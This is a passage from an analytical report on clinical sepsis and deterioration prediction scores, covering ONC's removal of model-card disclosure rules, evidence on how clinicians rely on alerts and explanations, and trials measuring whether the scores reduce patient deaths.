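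ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that the duty covers tools a vendor supplies as part of its certified product, even if someone else developed them. An EHR vendor would therefore have to describe a sepsis model that it supplied but a university built, though not one that a hospital built and installed by itself.

These disclosures cover the model in general and supply much of what is missing from a factor list, which covers only one patient's score. For example, a standard document stating that Epic had trained ESM v1 on billing codes and that antibiotics were among its inputs would have helped a hospital considering the model ask the right questions before the first alert. But HTI-1 required vendors only to report their results, not to reach a minimum accuracy.

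### Why ONC removed the duty

ONC proposed deleting these requirements in its HTI-5 rule on December 29, 2025, and published the final rule on October 28, 2026. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that ONC had wanted to remove 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria but removed only 14. ONC dropped many of its proposed changes after objections, but it kept this one. From December 28, 2026, certified software no longer has to support source attributes or let users view and modify them, and vendors no longer have to meet the program's risk-management requirements for prediction tools.

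ONC argues that the disclosures cost vendors money and that clinicians hardly used them. At the proposal stage, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. In the final rule, it also said that the burden discouraged investment and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule, according to Nonalgorithmic. The government estimates savings of $1.55 billion, but that figure covers all of HTI-5, so it can't be compared directly with the value of the model cards.

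The savings may not reach hospitals, either. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) notes that ONC expects developers to invest the money in new technology "rather than directly reduce costs on their end users".

The American Hospital Association was among the opponents and asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion as it was, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Hospital and clinician commenters argued that without standard disclosures, the work of vetting AI tools would shift to them, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). Some commenters also said that the main readers of a model card are the staff who choose, buy and oversee these tools, not the clinicians who use them at the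 bedside.

That last objection seems the most convincing. A nurse answering an alert has no reason to read about training data, so low use during care is little evidence of whether a purchasing committee found the document helpful. National Law Review attributes the finding of low use to reports from developers, who also bear the cost of compliance. However, the opponents' case as reported doesn't count the hospitals that rejected a model, changed a threshold or found a fault because of a disclosure. The rule had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed to end it, which left little time to collect such evidence.

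The FDA has not reviewed every score in use, which weakens ONC's argument that safety is the FDA's responsibility. The condition that clinicians be able to review the basis for a score doesn't solve this problem. The FDA won't exempt a sepsis alert even if it is fully documented, so its vendor can't get an exemption by publishing more.

Vendors can still provide model cards voluntarily, and hospitals can demand them. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into purchase contracts and requiring an updated set with every new version of a model. A large health system can probably negotiate these terms more easily than a small rural hospital, which is also less likely to have staff who can test a model. ONC has indicated that it may return to AI oversight in a later rule, HTI-6, but it hasn't committed to restoring the disclosures.

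## How far do clinicians rely on the scores, and do explanations change that?

Doctors and nurses who use the scores mostly say they treat a score as one more reason to look at a patient, then trust their own judgment. The FDA worries that hurried clinicians will instead follow a sepsis alert without checking it. In logs from five hospitals, clinicians appear to have dismissed most false alerts, but also many true ones. Explanations tend to make clinicians more confident, but the studies described here give little reason to think they help clinicians tell right scores from wrong ones.

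### What counts as appropriate reliance

A clinician relies on a score appropriately if she follows it when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Following a wrong score is overreliance, and ignoring a right one is underreliance.

Hospitals often report the share of alerts staff act on, but this agreement rate can't show whether they rely on the alerts appropriately. Suppose two nurses each get 100 sepsis alerts, 20 of them true, and each acts on 30, an agreement rate of 30%. The first nurse acts on 18 true alerts and 12 false ones, while the second acts on 6 true and 24 false, as we would expect if she picked 30 at random. The share of correct responses can mislead too, because a third nurse who ignored every alert would be correct 80% of the time.

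To tell these nurses apart, we need the share of true alerts that each one follows and the share of false alerts that she follows. The agreement rate mixes the two:

agreement rate = PPV × share of true alerts followed + (1 − PPV) × share of false alerts followed

The first nurse's agreement rate is 0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 15%, or 30%. If she moved to a ward where only 5% of alerts were true, it would fall to about 19%, even though she judged alerts as well as before.

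Trust ratings measure reliance less directly, because they record an attitude. In *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 clinicians at two Mass General Brigham hospitals about CONCERN, the score based on nurses' charting. The clinicians judged its accuracy mainly against their own impression of the patient. Their trust grew when the score agreed with them and usually shrank when it didn't. A score that only repeated what clinicians already thought would therefore be highly trusted but useless. Staff don't always ignore a score they distrust, either. Schwartz and colleagues cite earlier research in which physicians who didn't trust a model's output still watched the patient more closely.

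An alert is a prompt to examine the patient, so a nurse who follows a false alert by doing so hasn't made a mistake. Overreliance begins when a doctor diagnoses or treats sepsis because of the score when the other evidence points against that diagnosis.

### What staff say after an alert

Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues (2019), in *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System*, surveyed staff at their Philadelphia teaching hospital about a machine-learning sepsis alert introduced five months earlier. The system produced 362 alerts on patients outside intensive care during six weeks in late 2016, and the researchers surveyed staff within six hours of each one. Nurses responded for half of the alerts, and providers (physicians and other prescribers) responded for 30%.

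| Answer | Nurses (180) | Providers (107) |
|---|---|---|
| The patient had sepsis | 13% | 40% |
| They found something new after responding | 24% | 13% |
| Their view of the patient's sepsis risk did not change | 55% | 62% |
| The alert changed management | 30% | 9% |
| The alert was helpful | 42% | 16% |

Providers thought that 40% of the patients had sepsis, but only 9% said the alert changed what they did. Even if all of those changes were for patients they considered septic, the alert changed nothing for more than three quarters of such patients. Providers may have ignored useful warnings, which would be underreliance, or they may have already ordered antibiotics and had nothing left to change. The survey can't distinguish between these cases.

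The figures for perceived sepsis are less reliable than the table suggests. *Clinician Perception of the Effectiveness of an Automated Early Warning System*, an earlier conference abstract from the same survey, covers 247 alerts and reports that 38% of nurses and 67% of providers thought the patient had sepsis. That 38% is about 50 nurses, but the later paper's 13% is only about 23, so the two reports must have counted different answers as "sepsis".

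According to the abstract, the share of providers who found the alert helpful also rose, from 13% at six hours to 33% at 48 hours. Some providers may have come to agree with the alert as the illness developed. But only 30 of the 83 providers answered the second survey, and they may have been the ones who liked the alert more. Staff who found the alert unhelpful said it responded to irrelevant findings or to abnormalities they already knew about. Those who liked it mentioned better communication within the team and closer monitoring.

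Doctors in training at another academic health system had similar complaints. According to *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, 42 of 80 respondents found both the sepsis alert and the accompanying "sepsis advisor" unhelpful. Among the 67 who found at least one of them unhelpful, 75% said the tools often triggered alerts for patients who clearly weren't septic, and 69% said septic patients already had the right orders. Better specificity would help with the first complaint but not the second, because those alerts are correct but come too late to matter.

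### What the TREWS logs add

TREWS gives better evidence of how clinicians behave because it prompts a doctor or other prescriber to record whether the patient has sepsis. Alerts appear as an icon in the patient list, not a pop-up window, and the clinician opens a page with the reasons for the alert and enters an evaluation. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians evaluated 89% of alerts, whereas most such systems have reported response rates of only 6% to 45% or need dedicated staff.

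The developers at Johns Hopkins later checked which of the patients met a definition of sepsis based on their health records. The table shows their counts from two years at five hospitals, scaled to 1,000 evaluated alerts.

| | Sepsis by the later definition | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician confirmed sepsis | 191 | 186 | 377 |
| Clinician dismissed the alert | 79 | 544 | 623 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

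Clinicians confirmed 71% of the true alerts and 25% of the false ones, so they were using information beyond the alert. But they dismissed 79 true alerts, and about half of the alerts they confirmed were for patients who didn't meet the definition.

The 79 can't safely be counted as underreliance, or the 186 as overreliance. Clinicians recorded whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, so a doctor could correctly dismiss an alert on a patient who became septic the next day. Some of the 186 patients probably had an infection that the doctor would have treated as sepsis without any alert.

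The definition also makes clinicians look more accurate than they are, because it depends on orders that a doctor will usually write after confirming sepsis but may not write after dismissing the alert. Some wrong confirmations and some wrong dismissals will therefore count as right.

For a stricter analysis of dismissals, the developers included only septic patients who had no antibiotic order before the alert and then received antibiotics for at least four days, or until they died or left for hospice or another hospital. Clinicians evaluated 2,463 of these patients within three hours and dismissed the alert for 712 (29%). They were more likely to dismiss it in the evening or at night, and if the patient was younger, lacked key symptoms of sepsis, or was severely ill in general.

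The first pattern complicates the case for early warning, because a score could add most for patients without obvious symptoms. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of health professionals' views, reports that they valued predictions when a patient's data were ambiguous. Clinicians' responses to TREWS alerts don't quite match that. Doctors may still have been reasonable to dismiss the alerts given what they could see, since most TREWS alerts were false by the later definition.

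Clinician characteristics had the strongest association with prompt evaluation of alerts. Emergency department staff were 22% more likely to evaluate an alert promptly than ward staff, and clinicians who had recently used the tool were 22% more likely than those who hadn't. Evaluation was less likely when the unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours, which is consistent with alert fatigue.

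### How users come to trust a score

In the *Human–machine teaming* interviews, 20 doctors and nurses at one of the TREWS hospitals explained why they used TREWS. Most couldn't say how it differed from the rule-based alert it had replaced, and some wrongly believed it checked each measurement against a fixed limit. They didn't think understanding the model's logic for an individual patient would change their decisions, and they had little time to look at displays of each factor's importance. They trusted TREWS because they had watched it work, colleagues had recommended it, or they knew how the developers had tested it. Emergency physicians and rapid response nurses at Duke also said their trust in Sepsis Watch depended on how accurate and useful they had found it.

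Personal experience is a weak test of how often alerts are true, though. In the TREWS logs, 1,965 clinicians evaluated alerts on 28,243 patients over two years, or about 14 patients each on average. If a quarter of alerts are true, about one clinician in ten will see at most one true alert among 14, and about as many will see six or more. The first group will reasonably conclude that the system is nearly worthless and the second that it is right almost half the time, even though both used the same system. A hospital could correct this by telling staff how often past alerts were true on their own ward.

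CONCERN users wanted explanations more than TREWS users did. They wanted to know how the model worked in general and what had turned a particular patient's mark yellow or red. CONCERN's dashboard already showed its five categories of input and the importance of each, but many users understood the system poorly, perhaps because the hospitals introduced it during the COVID-19 pandemic and had little chance to train them in person. Schwartz and colleagues noticed that many users looked for the one value that had caused the change, as if the model were a simple rule, but a model that combines many inputs may have no such value.

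The two sets of interviews probably differ because clinicians can check different things with each score. TREWS alerted only after a sign of organ dysfunction, so a doctor could confirm the problem at the bedside. CONCERN can turn red when nurses are charting more often, even if the vital signs look normal. A doctor who finds nothing wrong with the patient then has only the explanation to go on. Some CONCERN users didn't need much detail because they treated the score as just one more data point, which suggests that clinicians want more explanation when they intend to rely more on the score.

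None of these interviews is a neutral sample. The developers' own teams studied both systems, and the TREWS hospital had unusually high use.

### Scores as a starting point for diagnosis

*Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* (Blythe, Naicker and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with eight nurses and seven doctors at two hospitals in Brisbane, Australia. The hospitals use Q-ADDS, which, like NEWS2, adds up points for vital signs. Blythe and colleagues concluded that such a score is most useful when it helps clinicians think of possible causes, test them and choose between them.

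When a patient's score rises after an operation, a nurse who uses the score as a starting point checks whether he is bleeding, in pain, short of fluid or infected. A sepsis alert suggests infection before she has seen him. Blythe and colleagues therefore recommend that prediction models avoid naming a diagnosis until someone has physically assessed the patient.

A nurse interviewed by Butler and colleagues said that patients at her hospital had died while staff were treating them for sepsis, and that they turned out to have heart failure. She didn't say that a score had caused the error. But fixing on the wrong diagnosis can be dangerous in such cases, because intravenous fluids for sepsis can harm a patient with a failing heart.

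A factor list can steer clinicians in the same way. One physician in those interviews would read a list of contributing factors as advice about what to worry about, but would read it as an account of the calculation if the display said "if you want to know why this score is three, click here". Another expected a surgeon who saw a high cardiovascular score to call a cardiologist. The heading above the list could affect what clinicians do as much as the factors in it.

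In Brisbane, clinicians had less freedom to reject a score. When a patient's points reached an alert threshold, the nurse had to examine the patient and, at higher scores, notify a doctor. The larger hospital had about 150,000 alerts in 2019 for 116,000 admissions. Because the protocol required a response, we couldn't infer that nurses believed the score even if they responded to nearly every alert. Nurses in particular preferred models that encourage critical thinking to ones that prescribe strict protocols.

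### Nurses, doctors and experience

Nurses generally seem to get more from the scores than doctors do. In Philadelphia, nurses were more than three times as likely as doctors to say that an alert had changed management. A nurse can easily act on a weak warning by repeating the vital signs or watching the patient more closely, whereas a doctor has to decide on tests and treatment. Nurses may also know less about the plan for the patient, so an alert is more likely to give them new information.

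Nurses can also decide which warnings reach a doctor. The San Diego team behind COMPOSER sent its alerts to nurses because nurses open patients' charts more often than emergency physicians, who may have 15 to 20 patients at a time. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that the nurses passed on about 55% of the alerts and that the patients concerned were more likely to get timely antibiotics. The nurses may have helped, but they probably also passed on alerts for the patients who looked sickest, and doctors would have treated many of those patients promptly anyway.

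Some nurses used CONCERN to persuade doctors. One told Schwartz and colleagues that she could cite a red mark as evidence that a patient she was worried about needed intervention. The score doesn't change the nurse's mind in such a case, so a measure of her reliance would show no effect, but the score may still get the patient seen sooner. The Brisbane doctors gave more weight to hearing that a nurse was concerned than to the score.

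Only nurses worried about whether they were charting "correctly" for CONCERN. Some had changed their documentation, or said they would, so that the score would match their own impression of the patient. This makes the score less useful as a second opinion. If a nurse charts more because she wants the mark to turn red, a doctor may treat her concern and the red mark as separate pieces of evidence when both reflect her judgment.

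The doctors and nurses also wanted different outputs. The Brisbane doctors found a points score arbitrary and would have preferred the probability of an event such as cardiac or respiratory collapse. The nurses were more interested in advice on how to respond to each score.

There is less evidence on novices. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) summarizes earlier experiments in which experienced clinicians often dismissed a system's advice whether or not it was good, while novices relied too much on bad advice. Similarly, CONCERN users expected newly qualified staff to benefit most from the score, and expected to rely on it more themselves at night, when they cover patients they don't know.

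The TREWS logs measured clinicians' experience with the tool, not their clinical experience. Clinicians who had used it recently dismissed fewer true alerts. They may have learned what the system could do, or those who already liked it may have used it more. One TREWS user feared that many colleagues would follow a tool's instructions and "stop assessing". That fear concerns a loss of skill over years, which neither interviews after a few months nor a log of single decisions could detect.

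### Experiments on explanations

The experiment closest to sepsis care tested treatment advice. Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while making treatment decisions about real past patients. They based the advice on a published model, the AI Clinician, which uses data from four-hour periods to sort patients into 750 states. For each state, it recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, with five levels of each. The researchers compared clinicians' responses with and without charts explaining the recommendation.

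The explanations made the clinicians find the advice more useful and feel more confident in their own decisions, but didn't appear to change how often they agreed with the advice. With only 24 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on agreement.

The clinicians fell into four groups. Some ignored the advice in every decision, and others accepted at least part of it every time. A third group accepted or overrode each recommendation as a whole. The fourth group adopted some parts of a recommendation and adjusted others, for example by accepting the drug dose but giving less fluid or delaying it. Counting only exact agreement would classify such a decision as a rejection, although the advice had influenced it.

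We can't tell from this study whether the clinicians relied on the advice appropriately, because nobody knows the best treatment for an individual patient with sepsis. The model is also controversial among specialists because its recommendations often differ from what they think is right. Clinicians were right to ignore its advice whenever it was wrong.

Other experiments used tasks with answers the researchers could check. In one by Jacobs and colleagues, a mock system recommended antidepressants. Schwartz and colleagues note that clinicians trusted its incorrect recommendations, and adding explanations didn't solve the problem. Sivaraman and colleagues cite a series of studies in which explanations increased people's trust in a model even when that trust was unwarranted. These results support the FDA's concern about automation bias better than the single aeronautics paper that Cooley criticized.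 But choosing an antidepressant is a slow decision about a patient who is usually stable, and the mock system gave specific advice, whereas a sepsis score only prompts someone to check the patient.

To learn whether listing the factors that support a score improves reliance, researchers would have to show clinicians both right and wrong scores, with and without the list. A useful list would widen the gap between how often clinicians follow right scores and how often they follow wrong ones. Suppose they follow 70% of right scores and 40% of wrong ones without the list, and 80% and 50% with it. They now agree with the scores more often and probably trust them more, but the gap is still 30 percentage points, so they are no better at telling right scores from wrong ones.

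The result would also depend on why the scores were wrong. Clinicians can spot a mistyped value in a list, but the list can't show them that the model overestimates risk at their hospital, and it might make the wrong score more convincing. An experiment that used only one kind of error could therefore reach either conclusion, depending on the error. None of the experiments described here tested a sepsis or deterioration score in this way.

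### Do such experiments predict behavior at the bedside?

In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, a workshop position paper with no new data, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers put too much weight on trust, reliance, acceptance and accuracy in simplified tasks. They also criticize some of their own earlier work, including the 2023 experiment.

They first object that the usual experiment forces clinicians to accept or reject the advice, when in practice clinicians often use part of it. This is a serious problem when the advice is about doses. It matters less for TREWS, where clinicians do answer a yes-or-no question, though even there a doctor may dismiss the alert and still decide to check the patient again in an hour.

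The timing in experiments can also be unrealistic. Clinicians typically read a case, see the prediction and then decide. On a ward, the score may appear after the doctor has ordered antibiotics, when it is no longer needed, or while the doctor is busy with another patient. This problem especially affects the evidence on explanations, which can neither help nor mislead clinicians who don't read them. Participants who are paid to consider an explanation will look at it, but TREWS users said they rarely had time to.

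Another objection is that experiments in which wrong advice misleads clinicians usually end with the diagnosis, which is only part of a clinician's job. In a hospital, a wrong suggestion might still lead to a test or an early follow-up that helps the patient. A tool can also be useful in ways its designers didn't plan, such as when staff use an explanation to justify a decision to colleagues. TREWS users, for example, valued the tool for helping them decide which emergency patients to see next, which an experiment on diagnosis wouldn't measure.

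*Over-Relying on Reliance* recommends building experiments around clinicians' real work, but doesn't propose giving up these measures. It also warns against applying a result from a tool used in one role, such as an expert adviser, to a tool used in another, such as an alarm.

Despite this criticism, the experiments still show that clinicians can follow wrong advice, and that an explanation can raise their confidence without improving their decisions. A hospital therefore shouldn't choose a display just because staff say they like it. But we can't use a percentage from an antidepressant experiment to estimate how often clinicians would follow a wrong sepsis score. Overreliance could be less common at the bedside, because staff can examine the patient, or more common, because they have less time and more to do.

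The argument that wrong advice may still lead to something useful is strongest for false alerts, because they bring a nurse to the bedside who can find that the patient is well or has a different problem. The argument hardly applies when a doctor gives antibiotics and fluids without that bedside check, and it doesn't apply at all when a score is wrongly low. The TREWS logs record responses only to alerts that appeared, so they can't be used to measure how often a low score led staff to wait.

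## Do patients do better when a score is in use?

Patients may do better when a score is in use, but there is little evidence that Epic's models have this effect. Two large randomized trials found fewer deaths when staff could see a score or an alert. One tool relies on nurses' charting patterns, and the other is a bedside rule without machine learning. The widely quoted falls in sepsis deaths of 18% with TREWS and 17% with COMPOSER come from non-randomized studies, and much of each fall might have happened without the tool.

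### From a correct alert to a life saved

An alert can accurately identify patients in danger without improving their outcomes. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients* (2013), 10.4% of patients with an alert died, compared with 1.2% of those without one. But notifying a nurse about the patients with alerts did not change how many went to intensive care or how many died.

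An alert saves a life only if staff haven't already recognized the problem, they act on the warning, and earlier treatment makes the difference. The Michigan figures for ESM v2 allow a rough estimate of the benefit. The model flagged 25 septic stays in advance per 1,000 hospital stays. Suppose staff hadn't yet recognized half of these, responded to 70% of the alerts on them, and gave antibiotics three hours sooner. The New York study found 4% higher odds of death per hour of delay, so treating three hours sooner would lower a 10% risk of death to about 9%. This would avoid one death in roughly 11,000 stays, or about 2% of sepsis deaths, and staff would have to deal with about 1,800 false flags over the same stays.

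The assumptions are invented, and delay may be more dangerous in patients whose condition nobody has recognized. Still, when a study reports 17% or 18% fewer deaths, either a stronger mechanism than this or something else must explain the difference.

Few studies measure whether using a score benefits patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, covered 11 studies of sepsis alerts in emergency departments, and only three of them looked at patient outcomes or care.

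Studies that measure patient outcomes differ mainly in how they choose the comparison group. Random assignment is the most reliable method, because the groups then differ only by chance. Researchers often randomize whole wards, since a nurse who gets alerts for one patient may start to treat other patients differently. The next most reliable method is to compare patients just above and just below an alert threshold, because those patients should be nearly alike. Comparing a hospital before and after it introduces a score is weaker, since other things also change over time, although a control group helps. The least reliable method is to compare patients whose clinicians responded to an alert with patients whose clinicians didn't, because whatever led to the response may also affect survival.

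### Randomized trials of sepsis alerts

Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) tested ESM v1 in one emergency department, where doctors saw a warning flag and a pharmacist received an automatic notification. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, reports results for 598 patients with sepsis. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours with standard care. Over the next 28 days, patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of the hospital, compared with 22.5 days with standard care.

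A gain of 1.6 days is surprisingly large for antibiotics that came 42 minutes sooner. Treatment that much earlier would lower a 10% risk of death to about 9.8% by the New York estimate, adding less than a tenth of a day per patient on average. The pharmacist may have improved care in other ways, patients may have gone home earlier, or the difference may be partly due to chance. The measure combines survival with length of stay, so it can improve even if just as many patients die. With about 300 patients in each group, the trial was too small to detect a modest change in deaths.

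The same review describes a cluster-randomized trial at a Thai hospital, where the model had an AUROC of 0.93. The share of septic patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 minutes to 46. When staff already treat most patients within an hour, an accurate alert can't make treatment much faster.

Scott and colleagues found no improvement when they made septic-shock alerts visible to staff in a randomized order. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, the rate of early treatment was 39.0% with the alerts and 38.9% without them, and the alerts had no material effect on shock or on the time to antibiotics. Shimabukuro and colleagues reported fewer deaths with a machine-learning alert, but their trial had only 142 patients, and a few deaths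 can decide the result of a trial that small.

SCREEN, a trial on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals, was large enough to measure an effect on deaths. The protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, called for 65,250 patients. The software used qSOFA, a short bedside score, to generate alerts and sent them to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team. The bedside nurse and a doctor both had to acknowledge each alert.

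SCREEN used a stepped-wedge design. For the first two months, the software recorded alerts on every ward without showing them to staff. Every two months after that, alerts became visible on five more randomly chosen wards, until all 45 had them. Arabi and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in December 2024 that the risk of dying in the hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with visible alerts (relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93).

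In a stepped-wedge trial, the data without alerts come mostly from the early months and the data with alerts mostly from later ones, so the analysis has to separate the effect of the alert from everything else that changed. SCREEN began in October 2019, a few months before the COVID-19 pandemic. According to *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*, the hospitals turned some of the wards over to COVID-19 patients during the study. This makes it hard to compare those wards with how they were a year earlier, although randomizing the order in which wards started using the alert and adjusting for time period help.

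If the SCREEN result holds, it supports screening patients for sepsis more than it supports any particular model. The trial's alert used qSOFA, which the 2026 guidelines rate below SIRS and the early warning scores as a screening tool, so a hospital doesn't seem to need the most accurate score to benefit. SCREEN compared an alert with no alert, so it doesn't show whether ESM v2 would save more lives at a hospital that already screens with NEWS2.

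### Randomized trials of deterioration alerts

*A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* tested whether alerts work better when they go straight to a rapid response team. The trial included 571 patients on eight medical units at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis. The software sent alerts to the team for one group and hid them for the other. The share of patients who moved to intensive care was almost the same in both groups, at 17.8% and 18.2%, but a trial of this size could easily have missed a one-quarter reduction in these transfers.

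The CONCERN trial was about 100 times larger. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* covers 74 hospital units, half of which displayed the colored mark on the patient list. Hospital policies on deteriorating patients stayed the same in both groups. The preprint gives these results:

| First event during the stay | CONCERN units (33,024 stays) | Usual-care units (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
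|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |

A hazard ratio compares how fast an event occurs in two groups, so 0.64 means that patients died at a 36% lower rate than those in the comparison group. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly. The preprint also reports an 11.2% shorter stay, but the average stays it lists, 157.9 and 172.7 hours, differ by 8.6%.

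A 36% fall in deaths would be remarkable for a tool that shows clinicians a colored mark, and the way the researchers counted deaths may have exaggerated the fall. The analysis stopped at each patient's first event, so a patient who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there counted as a transfer, not a death. Because CONCERN units had more transfers, the analysis may have missed some of their deaths.

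The extra transfers can't easily explain the whole difference in deaths. At the usual-care rates, the CONCERN units would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers. They had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers. Even if all 58 extra patients had later died, their deaths would make up less than half of the 133. But a count of all deaths, regardless of earlier events such as transfer, would be much more convincing.

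The trial also excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate order before any of these events. Suppose a red mark leads a doctor to discuss the outlook with a dying patient, who then asks for such an order. The analysis excludes that patient but counts the death of a similar patient on a usual-care unit who never had that conversation.

NEJM Journal Watch calculates that CONCERN would prevent one death for every 250 patients, based on raw death rates of 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% with usual care. Even if the trial is right, this probably overstates the benefit, because 12 of the 37 usual-care units were intensive care units, compared with 9 of the 37 CONCERN units. The adjusted ratio gives a figure closer to one death for every 300 patients.

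The developers interpret the increase in transfers as a sign that staff rescued patients earlier, but their protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, had listed fewer unplanned transfers as one of the trial's aims. Their interpretation is reasonable if the fall in deaths is real. If it isn't, the trial shows that the mark led to more transfers to intensive care. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in 2025, and a correction followed.

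Pooling the trials has not shown whether patients do better. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, searched for randomized trials up to February 2026, followed up registered ones until July, and found 28 trials of alerts, scores and continuous monitors. For prediction models compared with standard care, the odds ratio for death was 1.22, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 2.31. If 5% of patients would die with standard care, anywhere from 3% to 11% could die with a model. The odds ratio for transfer to intensive care was 0.95 (0.58 to 1.52). They rated their confidence in these estimates as very low.

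The pooled mortality result of 1.22 comes from six trials with 13,716 observations in total, fewer than a quarter of the number in CONCERN alone, so it can't include CONCERN's full results. Yin and colleagues left hazard ratios out of the main calculation because they can't be pooled directly with odds ratios. The smaller trials that were pooled have too few observations, even together, to show a benefit or rule one out, so the 1.22 shouldn't be taken as a sign of harm or as evidence against CONCERN's findings.

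### The 18% fall in deaths with TREWS

Adams and colleagues (2022) followed 590,736 patients at five hospitals that used TREWS and focused on 6,877 with sepsis whose alert came before any antibiotics. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours than when they didn't. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* gives the relative reduction as 18.2%.

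Both groups of patients were at hospitals with TREWS, so the study compares prompt responses to alerts with late or absent ones. It doesn't show how many patients would have died without the system. Some doctors who confirmed an alert within minutes had probably suspected sepsis already and would have treated the patient just as quickly without the alert.

In the TREWS logs, clinicians were also more likely to dismiss alerts on patients who lacked key symptoms or were severely ill in general. These patients may be more likely to die however clinicians respond. The table shows invented figures for 1,000 septic patients in a hospital where confirming an alert has no effect on survival.

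| | Patients | Die | Alert confirmed within 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical symptoms | 600 | 12% | 80% |
| Unclear symptoms and other serious illness | 400 | 20% | 40% |

In this hypothetical example, clinicians promptly confirm the alert for 640 patients, three quarters of whom have typical symptoms, and 14.0% of the 640 die. Among the other 360, most of whom have unclear symptoms, 17.3% die. The difference is 3.3 percentage points, the same as in the real study, even though prompt confirmation prevents no deaths in the example.

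Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences in severity, but the record often omits what the doctor noticed at the bedside, so the adjustment may not remove all of this bias. The bias could also run the other way if doctors respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death, and the true benefit would then be larger than 3.3 points. The study is good evidence that patients do better when clinicians confirm alerts promptly, but it can't establish that TREWS reduces deaths by 18%.

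### Before and after COMPOSER

The San Diego team compared septic patients in two emergency departments before and after COMPOSER's alerts went live in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* covers 5,065 patients from the 705 days before and 1,152 from the 145 days after. The death rate fell from 10.3% to 9.5%.

The reported effect, a reduction of 1.9 percentage points (17%), is more than twice as large as the observed fall in the death rate. The researchers used data from the months before the launch to model how deaths varied with the season, patients' age and illness, COVID-19 and how busy the departments were. The model predicted that, without COMPOSER, 11.4% of patients (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%) would have died in the period after the launch, compared with the 9.5% who did. That period ran from December to April, and sepsis deaths tend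 to be higher in winter, so it was reasonable to expect some increase. But over half of the 22 lives that COMPOSER is reported to have saved depend on this predicted increase rather than on the observed fall.

The changes in treatment also seem too small to explain the benefit. The share of patients who received antibiotics on time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or about 21 more patients. Even if timely antibiotics had saved all of them, that would not quite account for 22 lives. Compliance with the full set of recommended steps rose by 5 percentage points, or about 58 more patients, so better use of fluids and repeat tests may also have contributed.

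Alternatively, the alert may have changed who counted as septic. The study's definition required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both. The departments recorded 7.2 septic patients a day before the launch and 7.9 after it, an increase of about 110 patients over the 145 days. If all 110 were mildly ill and survived, the death rate among the rest was 10.5%, slightly above the rate before the launch. This is an extreme assumption, and winter infections could explain the increase in septic patients. Median severity at onset was also the same in both periods, though a median can easily stay the same when 10% of the patients are milder cases.

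The fall in deaths was significant at the safety-net hospital but not at the referral center. The researchers say that no other improvement project was under way. They acknowledge that a new alert may raise awareness only for a while, and five months is too short to rule that out. They didn't measure what happened to patients without sepsis, some of whom may have received antibiotics because of a false alert.

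These problems are common to before-and-after studies. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*, warn that other events occurring at the same time may strongly confound such studies. *Digital innovation in healthcare*, a study of 718,000 English patients, found that the odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after hospital groups introduced sepsis screening tools. When the researchers adjusted for the trend before the tools were introduced, the reduction was significant in only two of the three groups. In the third group, the tool may not have caused the improvement that a simple before-and-after comparison would show.

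### Two studies of the Epic Deterioration Index

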